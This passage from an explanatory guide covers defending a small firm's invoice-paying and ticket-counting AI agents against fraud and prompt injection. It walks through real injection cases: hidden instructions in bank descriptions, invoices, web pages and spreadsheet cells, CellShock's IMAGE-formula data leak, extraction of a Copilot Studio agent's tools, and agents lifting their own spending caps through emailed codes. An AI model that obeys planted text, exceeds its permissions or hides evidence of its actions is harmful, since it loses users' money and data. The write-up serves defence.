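An administrator can turn on Microsoft's Block Download setting, which prevents Cowork from obtaining download links to protected files. People can then view those files only in a browser, and can't download, print or sync them or open them in the desktop versions of Word and Excel. Marlow might accept this for payroll files and contracts, but probably not for spreadsheets that employees edit all day. The setting can cover a whole SharePoint site or only files with a certain sensitivity label. But Copilot can still read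 the protected files, so a hijacked agent could copy a few lines from a contract into an image address without needing a download link.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a broader restriction, where the assistant answers from internal sources and uses outside email only when the user asks. They accept that the assistant might then miss relevant information. The restriction could suit a manager who mostly asks about company policies and projects, but it would make Marlow's inbox agent useless, because nearly everything it reads comes from outside the company.

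## Paying vendors from emailed invoices

To steal money through Marlow's invoice job, a thief only has to get a different account number into a payment that Marlow was going to make anyway. The payment sends the money to the thief, so the attack doesn't need a hidden image or a file-sharing link. Companies had procedures against this long before they had agents. An agent can do much of the work in those procedures, but giving it control of the wrong steps can remove their protection.

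### From invoice to reconciled payment

According to *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a blog post by the vendor Eftsure, agents already read invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare payment runs, and in some companies they can also start the payments. A careful version of the job at Marlow has seven steps.

1. Receive the invoice. Fixed software checks the sender, strips hidden text and saves the original file. The agent can tell an invoice from a quote or a payment reminder.
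2. Extract its fields. The agent finds the supplier's name, the invoice and order numbers, the items, the total and the bank account, whatever the layout. Fixed software confirms that the items add up to the total and that Marlow hasn't received the same invoice before.
3. Match it with the purchase order and the delivery record. This is the *three-way match*, which confirms that Marlow ordered the goods, received them and is paying the agreed price. The agent can work out that "4 kW mtr" on the invoice is "electric motor, 4 kW" on the order. Fixed software compares the quantities and prices, and a person settles any difference.
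4. Check the vendor master file. Fixed software compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file. If they differ, the payment stops and a person takes over.
5. Approve the payment. The agent can gather the documents on one page, but a person decides.
6. Pay. Fixed software sends the payment to the bank with the account number from the vendor master file, never one from an email. The agent has no part in this step.
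7. Reconcile. Fixed software pairs each payment on the bank statement with an invoice. The agent can suggest explanations for whatever is left over, such as a bank fee, and a person confirms them.

The comparisons in steps 2 and 3 need separate software because agents get them wrong, even though they may look simple. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price accounted for 79% of these cases, and a program that compares each charge with past charges and the agreed price would catch both.

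Outsiders can reach the last step too, because whoever sends Marlow money writes the description on the bank statement. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on Bunq, a digital bank. Blue41 sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction for the bank's AI assistant in the description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the instruction and could then be used for phishing. Marlow's agent should therefore have no tools for moving money when it reads bank statements.

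Reconciliation also won't catch a payment to a thief if the thief's account number is in Marlow's records, because the payment on the bank statement will match those records.

### The scale of business email compromise

In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier by email, often to redirect a payment. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 complaints about it in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion, up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, though a few very large thefts probably pull it up. The victims include home buyers as well as companies. CyberScoop reports that victims sent most of the money by wire transfer.

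The FBI can count only the cases that people report to it, while surveys also pick up failed attempts. In January 2026, the Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 465 corporate finance staff about the previous year (AFP, 2026). Business email compromise had affected 74% of their organizations, up from 63% a year earlier, according to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026). But 59% of the respondents worked for organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, so the figure may not hold for a company of eighty people.

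The criminals mostly posed as vendors or executives and asked for changes to payment instructions. Thirty-nine percent of organizations had also received genuine emails that criminals had intercepted. Checks that only look for fake senders would miss many of those emails.

### A $48,200 invoice with a new bank account

Suppose Marlow ordered 40 motors at $1,205 each from Calder Motors, a longtime supplier, and the motors have arrived. An invoice for $48,200 comes by email with the right order number, items and prices. It also has a new account number and a note that Calder has changed banks.

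Calder may really have changed banks. Otherwise, a thief has forged Calder's exact email address, registered a domain that looks like Calder's, or broken into Calder's real mailbox.

SoftCo's *The new face of AP fraud*, another vendor's blog post, describes a Quebec packaging manufacturer that says it lost CA$203,664 to a scammer using a look-alike domain. The company had received a genuine invoice from its insurance broker. Eight days later, it received an email with the same subject line, copies of the real invoices and new bank details, sent from a domain ending in "-ca.com" instead of ".ca". The company paid, and discovered the fraud more than a month later when the real broker called about the unpaid invoice.

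One of AFP's respondents says a scammer took control of a key vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which went through every normal approval step. The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and staff entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

Marlow can put the Calder invoice through four checks.

The three-way match passes no matter who sent the email, because it tests whether Marlow owes the money, and Marlow does owe Calder $48,200. It would stop a thief who invented an order, but not one who copied a real invoice.

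As with Harrow Gaskets, DMARC can catch a forged address and checking the vendor master file can catch a look-alike domain, but neither detects a mailbox that an attacker has taken over.

Anomaly detection compares the invoice with Calder's earlier ones. If those averaged $45,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000, this one is (48,200 − 45,000) / 4,000 = 0.8 standard deviations above average, which is unremarkable. The new account triggers an alert because Marlow has never paid it. But a real change of banks would trigger the same alert, so Marlow still needs to ask Calder whether the change is real.

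The last check is to call Calder at the number already in the vendor master file. A thief who controls Calder's email probably doesn't control its phones, so the person who answers can say whether the new account is genuine.

| Check | Forged exact address | Look-alike domain | Taken-over mailbox | Genuine change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| DMARC | Fails, if Calder uses it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
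| Sender's address against the vendor master file | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Anomaly detection | Flags the account | Flags the account | Flags the account | Flags the account |
| Call to the number on file | Exposes the fraud | Exposes the fraud | Exposes the fraud | Confirms the change |

Only the call can show whether a change is genuine or came from a taken-over mailbox. In AFP's survey, 94% of organizations said they make such calls, and 63% rated them very effective, the highest share for any of the eight measures covered. These ratings are opinions, since AFP didn't compare the losses of companies that call with those of companies that don't.

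Calling to confirm new bank details works only if the number is right. Another AFP respondent described an accounts-payable team that received new bank details from someone posing as a client and confirmed them by calling the number in the same email. The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the correct account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, which was returned because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires.

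A patient thief could also start with a harmless-looking email about a new phone number and send the new bank details a month later, so Marlow should confirm a change of phone number by calling the old one. Marlow should also make the call itself rather than trust an incoming call from a familiar voice. Criminals may need only a few seconds of audio to clone a voice, according to *How to spot a fake AI generated invoice*, from the accountancy body ICAEW. It's safer to ask Calder to read out its new account number than to read the number to Calder, since a busy person may just say yes.

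### What the calls cost

If Marlow's suppliers change their bank details 12 times a month and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take three hours a month. At an assumed labor cost of $40 an hour, that is $120 a month, or $10 a call. The $48,200 at stake would pay for 4,820 calls, or about 33 years of calling. Calling every time is worthwhile even if just one change in several thousand is a fraud of this size that only a call would stop.

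With 300 invoices a month, calling about every one would take 75 hours, which would be hard to justify. Software with fixed rules finds the 12 invoices with a changed account, and calling about only those would take 3 hours.

The other drawback is delay. If nobody at Calder answers until Thursday, the payment waits until then, which seldom matters on an invoice due in 30 days. An email saying the payment can't wait is a reason for more care, and AFP advises companies to examine emergency payments closely.

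Having the agent confirm changes by email would save the three hours, but it wouldn't protect against a mailbox takeover, because the thief would receive the agent's question and answer it.

### How an agent changes the risk

Business email compromise already works on people, and an agent has some advantages over them, such as not skipping a check of the bank details because it's tired or rushed. But an invoice can also contain hidden instructions for the agent, as in Barracuda's example.

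An agent also acts faster than a clerk. When a clerk pays invoices every Thursday, colleagues and suppliers have until then to notice a problem. An agent that pays invoices as they arrive could send several fraudulent payments overnight. Marlow can keep the delay by having the agent prepare payments immediately but releasing them only on Thursdays.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how often people can talk an agent into paying the wrong recipient. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which participants tried to persuade a simulated bank's payment agent, through chat, to break its payment policy. Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 attacks against 14 models. In one version, every transfer the model requested went through. In the other, a fixed program first checked each transfer against the policy, including its list of approved recipients.

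In the parts of the test that had a list of approved recipients, the models paid an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (about 0.2%) without the check. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, while 25,370 runs still included a payment to an approved recipient. The models issued payment requests about equally often with and without the check, so the difference in unapproved payments came from the check.

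Attackers caused most of the 140 wrong payments by typing a forged notice, made to look like output from the agent's own verification tool, that the recipient had already passed. This worked at least once on seven of the 14 models. It didn't work on the program, because the program looked up the recipient again and ignored the conversation.

Uchibeke's company makes the check, and the attackers in this test talked to the agent directly instead of sending it invoices. Half of the wrong payments came from two contest sessions, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on whether a skilled attacker turns up. Choosing one of the five models that made no wrong payments may therefore not be enough to protect a company.

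*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a study of agents that operate cryptocurrency wallets, had a similar result on a very small scale. Two Claude models ignored a fake invoice with an attacker's address in it. Both also proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service they had found in some documentation, but a list of approved recipients blocked it. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

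A list of approved recipients would also stop Marlow's agent from paying the new "Calder" account directly. The list wouldn't help once someone had added that account to it, which is the goal of a bank-change fraud.

### Separation of duties

Accountants deal with this through *separation of duties*, which means that no one person controls enough steps to steal money, or lose it by mistake, alone. At Marlow, one employee maintains the vendor master file and another approves payments, so a thief who fools the first still has to get past the second.

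An agent can accidentally undo the separation of roles. It's easiest to set up with a single login that can do everything, but then an attacker only has to fool it once to get a fraudulent invoice paid. Marlow can avoid this by giving each role its own permissions.

| Role | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read invoices, orders, delivery records and the vendor master file; draft payments | Change supplier details; approve or send payments |
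| Employee in charge of the vendor master file | Change supplier details after a call | Approve payments |
| Approver | Accept or reject a drafted payment | Change supplier details or the draft |
| Payment software | Send approved payments | Create or change them |

A second agent would give weaker protection as the approver. It would probably read the same email, or the first agent's summary of it, so the same false statement could mislead both. Running the second agent on a different model might help a little. When Uchibeke replayed full conversations, 73 of 2,809 attacks led at least one model to pay an unapproved recipient, but no attack worked on more than five of the 14 models. But if a thief sends an email from Calder's real account, no model can tell from the text that a thief wrote it.

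Separate logins only help if the agent can't get the codes for accounts it isn't supposed to use. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale gave agents access to an email account that received one-time passwords, and nine out of ten leading models bypassed the user's policies to lift their own spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). If Marlow's bank sends approval codes to the shared inbox, the agent that sorts the inbox can read them, and the bank will accept a code no matter who enters it.

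### The trip that cost nothing

Permissions can also be too broad within a single task. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that Tenable, a security firm, built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for making agents. Customers could use it to book a trip, look up a reservation and change details such as the dates or the number of guests. Tenable filled the system with invented customers and credit card numbers, and gave the agent restrictive instructions.

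The agent at first refused to describe its tools. Tenable reworded the request to look like the agent's instructions, and the agent listed all its tools. Tenable then asked for several reservations by number and received other customers' card details. The tool fetched only one record at a time, but the agent ran it several times.

Next, Tenable told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The agent needed permission to edit reservations, and in this system that permission covered every field, including the price.

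Tenable, which sells products for securing AI systems, designed the agent it attacked and doesn't report how many attempts failed, so its test doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But the mistake is easy to make with any spreadsheet. Suppose Marlow lets its agent correct suppliers' postal addresses in the vendor master file. If the permission covers the whole row, a hostile email could get the agent to change both the account number and the phone number Marlow would call to check it.

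Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if this means splitting up the data. Marlow could keep postal addresses in a separate spreadsheet that the agent can edit. The framework could also include a tool that lets the agent change only postal addresses.

### Approving an exact payment

Even with separate roles, a payment can change after someone approves it. Suppose a manager approves "Calder Motors, $48,200" at 10 a.m. At noon, someone changes Calder's bank account in the vendor master file without making the phone call. The payment run at 4 p.m. reads the file again and pays the new account, which the manager never saw.

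Marlow can prevent this by attaching the approval to the exact payment. When the manager approves it, the approval software computes

*h* = H(payee, account, amount, currency, invoice number)

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the account number produces a different fingerprint. The approval software signs the fingerprint, *h*, with a secret key. The payment software later recomputes the fingerprint from the payment it is about to make. It sends the money only if the two fingerprints match, the signature is valid and nobody has used the approval before. In the example, the fingerprints would differ and the payment would stop.

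The agent must not have access to the key that signs approvals, or it could sign its own. The manager should see the record that the software signs, not the agent's description of it. If each approval works only once, the agent can't reuse it to pay the same invoice twice.

This kind of check doesn't depend on how an attacker persuaded the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) makes the same point about comparing a payment's recipient and amount with limits set in advance.

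The method guarantees that Marlow pays what the manager approved, even if the approval was a mistake. If the thief's account was already on file at ten in the morning, the fingerprints match and the thief gets the money. The call to Calder therefore has to come before the approval. The signature also gives no protection if the manager approves payments without reading them.

### Known losses

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a company losing money because a deceived agent paid a fraudulent invoice. That may be because few companies let agents send payments, or because victims don't disclose their losses. The FBI's statistics wouldn't reveal such a case. In its 2025 figures for business email compromise, the 135 complaints and $30.3 million in losses linked to AI involve criminals who used AI, for example to write emails or clone voices.

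The closest cases involve cryptocurrency, where transfers are public. In May 2026, Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reported the theft of about $200,000 from a wallet associated with Grok, the chatbot on X. *Holding Agents Accountable* puts the loss at about $150,000. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership token that expanded what Grok was allowed to do, then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message and pass it to Bankrbot, a bot that could move the money. The message was a transfer order, and Bankrbot carried it out. In a bank-change fraud, the thief also first changes what the system permits and then sends a request that the system accepts.

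Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, gave away its entire holding of one token in February 2026 after a stranger asked for about $320. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists press reports that value the transfer at $250,000 and $442,000. The reports describe the transfer as the agent's mistake, so it isn't a clear case of deception.

Criminals have also begun to target AI agents that can make payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website with hidden instructions telling agents to pay a small "license fee" for software. Zscaler, the security company that discovered the site, tested it on 26 models, and four paid. The criminal's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the fee, so there is no evidence that the trick had worked on an agent outside Zscaler's tests.

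### How much money comes back

A company that has paid a thief should call its bank immediately and ask for a recall. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* also advises victims to request a letter of indemnity, which promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall proves wrong, and to file a complaint with full details of the transfer. The FBI can then ask the receiving bank to freeze the account.

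In 2025, the FBI did this in 3,900 cases involving all kinds of fraud. Banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to steal, or 58%. The share was 61% for transfers within the United States and, by subtraction, about 52% for transfers abroad. These figures probably overstate a typical victim's chances of getting money back, because the FBI takes up only cases that meet its criteria, and frozen money has not yet gone back to its owner.

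In AFP's survey, 24% of organizations with less than $1 billion in revenue that had experienced payment fraud recovered nothing, and another 24% recovered less than a tenth of what they had lost. Across organizations of all sizes, 30% recovered more than three quarters.

Recovering a fraudulent payment depends largely on whether the money is still in the first account it reached. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their attorneys. Their real attorneys contacted the receiving bank without success, but when the FBI asked for a freeze, the full amount was still there. In another case that year, the holder of the receiving account was also a fraud victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

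Marlow therefore can't count on recovering the $48,200, and its chances get worse each day that nobody notices the theft. The Quebec company took more than a month to notice. The day after the first payment to a new account, Marlow could call the supplier again, on the number already on file, and ask whether the money has arrived.

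## Compiling ticket counts and other spreadsheet reports

A wrong total in Marlow's Monday ticket report looks just like a right one, so Marlow needs a procedure whose results someone can check. Most of its steps don't need a model.

### A weekly count, step by step

1. Fix the period and the categories. Marlow counts the tickets that customers opened between Monday at 00:00 and Sunday at 23:59. The categories come from a written list that defines each one and includes "unclear". Without a list, the agent may write "seal leak" one week and "leaking seal" the next.
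2. Export every page of results. Ticket systems often return long lists in pages of, say, 100 tickets. A script requests pages until there are none left. An agent doing this itself may stop early and still report that it finished.
3. Remove duplicates. The script deletes repeated ticket numbers. If a customer opens two tickets about the same pump, Marlow needs a fixed rule on whether to count one fault or two.
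4. Classify. The model receives one ticket and the list of categories, has no tools, and returns one category. The script writes the category next to the ticket number.
5. Count. A spreadsheet formula counts how often each category appears.
6. Reconcile. The script checks the ticket numbers and the total against the ticket system's own records for the week.
7. Check a sample. An employee sorts thirty tickets by hand and compares the results with the model's.

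The model is essential only in step 4. It can also write the formula for step 5, which Marlow then keeps and reuses.

### Why the model shouldn't count by reading

The quicker way is to paste in all the tickets and ask for a table. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar task. Models received long lists of short, easily classified texts, such as app reviews and news headlines, and had to count how many belonged to each category. Other questions were about particular users or dates. A count that was off by one still earned 75% of the credit.

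Scores fell as the lists grew. GPT-5 scored 85.56 out of 100 on lists of about 8,000 tokens and 46.36 on lists of about 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.94 to 62.42. If Marlow's tickets average 300 tokens, 400 of them total 120,000 tokens, close to the longer length.

The models mostly had trouble finding the relevant items and adding them up, which a formula does perfectly. Classification was a smaller problem. When the researchers put the correct category next to every text, the scores of the four models they tried rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points. Bertsch and colleagues point out that software could add up the labels after a model has labeled each text separately, as Marlow's procedure does.

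Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. On lists of about 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance and gave no answer 64% of the time. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how long a row of identical items could get before models usually miscounted it. Across 77 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, the median gain in that length was zero.

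Newer models can still do better with tools. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the Oolong questions, with lists of about 128,000 tokens. The model scored 64% by reading the lists directly and 70% to 86% with four agent frameworks. The best framework was also cheaper, at $0.22 per question instead of $0.69. On the benchmark's own four tasks, though, each framework raised the model's accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others.

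Microsoft gave similar advice about COPILOT, an Excel function that called a language model from inside a cell. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* recommended it for labeling text but advised using ordinary formulas for any calculation that had to be accurate or reproducible. It also warned that the same COPILOT formula could give a different result later. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026), the function never left preview, and Microsoft scheduled its withdrawal for September 14, 2026. Other products still offer similar functions. Whichever tool Marlow uses, Marlow should store the model's labels as fixed values so that last month's report doesn't change when someone reopens it.

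### Four errors in 400 tickets

Suppose 400 tickets arrived last week and the model classifies each one correctly with 99% probability. The expected number of errors is 400 × 0.01 = 4. If the errors are independent, the probability of having none is

0.99<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.018

With a 1.8% chance each week, Marlow would get an error-free classification about one week a year. The totals would be right slightly more often, because two errors sometimes cancel out. The model would need to be right 99.83% of the time to have an even chance of an error-free week.

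Here is how the report might look with four misfiled tickets, and with a page of the export missing:

| Type of fault | Correct count | Four tickets misfiled | Last page missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal leak | 120 | 119 | 95 |
| Motor | 90 | 89 | 70 |
| Electrical | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| Fittings | 60 | 62 | 45 |
| Other | 60 | 59 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 300 |

The ticket system lists 400 tickets, so reconciling the totals reveals the missing page. It doesn't reveal the misfiled tickets, because moving a ticket from one row to another leaves the total unchanged. The totals would also match if the export had lost five tickets and duplicated five others, so the script also compares individual ticket numbers.

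Finding misfiled tickets requires someone to read some of them. If a share *e* of tickets is misfiled, a random sample of *n* tickets contains at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For Marlow's sample of thirty, this gives:

| Tickets misfiled out of 400 | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 4 (1%) | 26% |
| 20 (5%) | 79% |
| 40 (10%) | 96% |

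The weekly sample will probably show if a new model or a reworded category has caused serious trouble, but one week's sample is too small to confirm 99% accuracy. Marlow should keep the results, because after ten weeks the employee will have checked 300 tickets. If all 300 are right, the true error rate is probably below about 1%.

Real errors often aren't independent. If "seal leak" is vaguely defined, the model may put every drip from a loose fitting in that category, and managers could mistake the result for a trend in seals. Four scattered errors would rarely change what managers decide, except in a small category. If two customers report an electric shock and the model misfiles one of the reports, the count is half what it should be. An employee should read all tickets that might concern safety, and could find them by searching for words like "shock" and "burn" instead of relying on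 the model's categories.

### How well agents build spreadsheets

Marlow could also have an agent build the workbook. Agents now do well on short, self-contained spreadsheet problems. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, is a benchmark of 912 questions from online Excel forums. Experts later checked 400 of them, and two companies that sell spreadsheet tools report scores above 90% on those 400. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports 91.25% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. The other score is from GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*.

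Scores are much lower for whole business workbooks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks based on company accounts and other financial data, and each task averages 11.8 sheets and 593.5 cells to change. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 34.89%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 26.79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 23.68%. The official leaderboard lists only models tested in March 2026, so newer models may well do better.

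| Kind of task | Cells Opus 4.6 got right | Tasks it got entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Building a financial model | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50.38% | 12.00% |

A task counts as right only if every cell matches the answer, including those the agent should have left alone. Opus therefore failed about half of the template tasks despite getting 92% of the cells right. Those tasks are the closest to Marlow's report, with about one sheet and 66 cells to change. Opus scored 62.5% on chart tasks, which are scored differently.

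Opus failed mainly because it didn't look at enough of the workbook or changed the wrong cells. In one task, it wrote textbook formulas that pointed to the wrong rows, and got 4.1% of the cells right. Dedicated products weren't better. The best of them, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4% on 30 difficult tasks. *MBABench* (2026), another test of whole finance spreadsheets, also found that performance dropped significantly as tasks got harder.

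Asking an agent to fix an existing report is riskier than it may seem. The debugging tasks included double counting errors, which can easily affect a ticket report. GPT-5.2, the best model at fixing these errors, corrected only 56.6% of the affected cells.

Results also vary between identical runs. Sigurðarson's company, GRID, ran the same agent five times on 100 of the forum tasks, with the model set to pick its most likely next token every time. The agent passed 12 of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others. GPT for Work found that 7 of its 11 real failures succeeded in at least half of ten repeat runs. One of its typical slips was a missing dollar sign in a formula. In Marlow's report, the correct formula for the first category might be

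`=COUNTIF($B$2:$B$401, D2)`

The dollar signs keep the range fixed when someone copies the formula down to the other categories. Without them, the second category's formula starts at row 3 and the third's at row 4, so tickets near the top can drop out of the count. Reconciliation would reveal the missing tickets if the total came to less than 400.

Marlow can avoid most of this variation by having the agent build the workbook once, having an employee check it, and reusing it every Monday with new data. The agent also needs to see the results of its formulas. Sigurðarson explains that agents often create Excel files with openpyxl, a library that can write formulas but can't calculate them, so an agent may never see that a formula gives an error. GRID sells software that calculates formulas, but free programs such as LibreOffice can also calculate simple ones like this.

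### Instructions in tickets and supplier files

All of these checks depend on the text in the spreadsheet being trustworthy, but strangers can write tickets. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists several other ways outside text can get into a spreadsheet, including tables copied from websites, supplier templates and tools that turn incoming emails into rows.

A ticket can contain an instruction to file all leaks under "Other". If the model reads 50 tickets at a time, that instruction could change the labels of the other 49, so step 4 gives the model one ticket at a time. Someone could also skew the count without instructions, by sending 40 fake complaints about one motor. These would pass the reconciliation, because the tickets exist. Counting only tickets with the serial number of a pump Marlow has sold would exclude most of them.

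Tickets can do much more damage when the agent that reads them has access to a database. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article from the security firm Trend Micro, describes two such attacks. In one, an agent sorting tickets followed hidden instructions and encrypted every email address in the customer table, so that only the attacker could read them. In the other, an agent posted login tokens in a public comment thread. Both agents used only tools and permissions their operators had given them, so their logs looked normal. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, and the article doesn't report how many attempts failed. Marlow's count needs only an export of the week's tickets, so its agent shouldn't have a connection to the database.

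Supplier price lists are a particular risk because a supplier benefits if the agent misreads them. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) describes a developer's test in which Claude had to pick the cheapest of three invented cloud-hosting offers, each in an Excel file. The developer tried to make Claude choose the most expensive one.

The first attempt used hidden cells, an invented pricing law and text imitating system messages. Claude Sonnet 5 ignored all of it, warned the user and picked the cheapest offer.

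For the second attempt, the developer converted the expensive offer's prices from euros to dollars at the correct rate, so a person reading the file would see accurate prices. A cell in white text gave the exchange rate as 0.68 euros to the dollar instead of about 0.86, which made the offer look about a fifth cheaper than it was. Sonnet 5 and the more advanced Opus 5 both used the false rate and chose the expensive offer. No data left the company, and the file contained no instruction.

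The answer's format made the mistake harder to notice, because the developer had asked for a fixed set of fields and none was for the exchange rate. Sonnet usually left the rate out, while Opus usually added a note about it.

The developer then asked the models to screen the files for hidden instructions. Sonnet approved all three, but Opus noticed the white text. The developer changed the text to a normal color and put it on the third line of a cell that displayed only the first line or two. Opus approved that version, and the comparison still went wrong. This was one person's experiment, and the article doesn't give success rates, but the trick doesn't depend on a quirk of one model, because the task required an exchange rate and the file provided one.

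If Marlow compares gasket prices this way, it should give the agent an exchange rate from its bank and require the report to list every rate used, with its date and source. It could also have suppliers enter their prices in a web form that accepts only numbers and a currency.

### CellShock and formulas that send data out

Spreadsheet formulas can leak data through web addresses, just as images in messages can. IMAGE and WEBSERVICE in Excel, and IMPORTDATA and IMPORTXML in Google Sheets, request an address as soon as the spreadsheet calculates the cell. HYPERLINK requests it only after someone clicks the link.

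PromptArmor's *CellShock* shows how an attacker could use this against Claude for Excel, Anthropic's add-in, which was in a private beta in November 2025.

1. The user creates a workbook with a confidential financial forecast.
2. The user finds a table of industry growth rates online and copies it into another sheet. The table contains instructions in blue text on a blue background, which describe a supposed service for turning figures into pictures.
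3. The user asks Claude to compare the forecast with the industry figures and make a chart.
4. Claude asks for permission to add a visualization to a range of cells. The request doesn't show the formula, and the user accepts.
5. Claude writes an IMAGE formula with a summary of the forecast in the web address. Excel requests the picture, and the attacker's server records the figures. The picture is a single white pixel, so the user sees an empty cell.

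Excel can warn users before a workbook connects to the internet, but it doesn't warn them about a workbook they created on their own computer, even if it contains outside data that was pasted in. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which no warning appears, such as when the user has marked the file as trusted.

In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded and concluded that the formula had failed. It then replaced the formula with an ordinary chart, which hid the evidence that the formula had already sent the data out.

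After PromptArmor reported the problem, Anthropic added a warning that shows the whole formula whenever the formula could contact an outside server. When PromptArmor tested the public beta on November 24, the warning didn't always appear, and it didn't show invisible characters, which could carry data in the address. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the attack much better, but the attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5, which users could choose instead.

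Ramp Sheets, an AI spreadsheet from the finance software company Ramp, had nearly the same flaw but no approval step. In PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, the hidden instructions are in white text on a white background. When the user asks for a comparison, the agent inserts the formula. PromptArmor reported the flaw on February 19, 2026, and followed up twice before Ramp replied on March 14. Ramp fixed it two days later.

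A third approach falls between the two. According to PromptArmor, as of May 2026 the add-in GPT for Excel and Sheets required approval only once per session, and that approval covered later edits. A user could approve a harmless heading change and never see a dangerous formula added later.

### A bug in Excel itself

Claude for Excel and Ramp Sheets used the formulas as designed, but CVE-2026-26144 was a programming error in Excel. Microsoft (2026) classified it in a March 10, 2026 advisory as cross-site scripting, in which a program fails to neutralize outside input and treats it as part of a web page. An attacker could use the error to make Copilot's Agent mode send data out without any action by the user.

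Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though its severity score was 7.5 out of 10. The company knew of no attacks and considered them unlikely. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) reports that just viewing a file in the preview pane could trigger the leak, but Microsoft's advisory says it could not.

Microsoft released a fix the same day, but customers have to install it. For companies that couldn't install it immediately, TechRadar suggested restricting the outside connections that Office programs can make, monitoring Excel's network requests or turning off Copilot's agent. A company that controls its own updates should confirm that every computer has the fix.

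### Why protections against macros miss plain text

Spreadsheets have carried attacks for decades. A macro is a small program stored in an Office file, and a macro virus uses one to run an attacker's code after someone opens the file. In formula injection, which doesn't need a macro, an attacker types a formula into a web form field, such as the description in a support ticket. Excel may calculate the formula when an employee exports the tickets and opens them.

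| Attack | What the attacker provides | What carries it out | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro virus | A program in the file | Office, when it runs the macro | Block macros in files from the internet |
| Formula injection | A formula in a text field | The spreadsheet, when it calculates the cell | Export every field as text |
| Instructions for an agent | An ordinary sentence | The agent, when it writes a formula or edits a cell | Limit the agent's formulas and edits |

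Office blocks macros in files that Windows has labeled as downloaded, and companies can also allow only macros with a trusted digital signature. Neither protection detects instructions to an agent written as ordinary text in a cell. Exporting every field as text doesn't help either, because the instructions are already text.

PromptArmor concludes that macro protections don't apply to these attacks. That is true of the sentence in the cell, but CellShock also needed a working formula and a connection to the attacker's server. Excel's settings for outside connections can still block that connection if an administrator turns them on for everyone and users can't bypass them by trusting a file.

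A false exchange rate doesn't need a formula or a connection, so none of these protections would stop it.

### Fixes and present status

| Flaw | Did the user have to approve? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CellShock, in Claude for Excel | Yes, but the request hid the formula | Anthropic added a warning that shows the formula; PromptArmor found gaps in it in November 2025 |
| Ramp Sheets | No | Fixed March 16, 2026 |
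| CVE-2026-26144, in Excel | No | Fixed March 10, 2026, for customers who install the update |

Claude for Excel is now available on all of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's guide, *Use Claude for Excel*, tells customers to use the tool only with trusted spreadsheets and to check any calculation that an audit depends on. It also says Claude asks for confirmation before risky operations.

A support article with the same title, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, lists the functions that require confirmation, including IMAGE, WEBSERVICE and IMPORTDATA but not HYPERLINK. The article also advises customers to avoid untrusted spreadsheets, including supplier files, shared documents and imported data. An export of support tickets is imported data, so opening Marlow's raw tickets in Claude for Excel would go against this advice.

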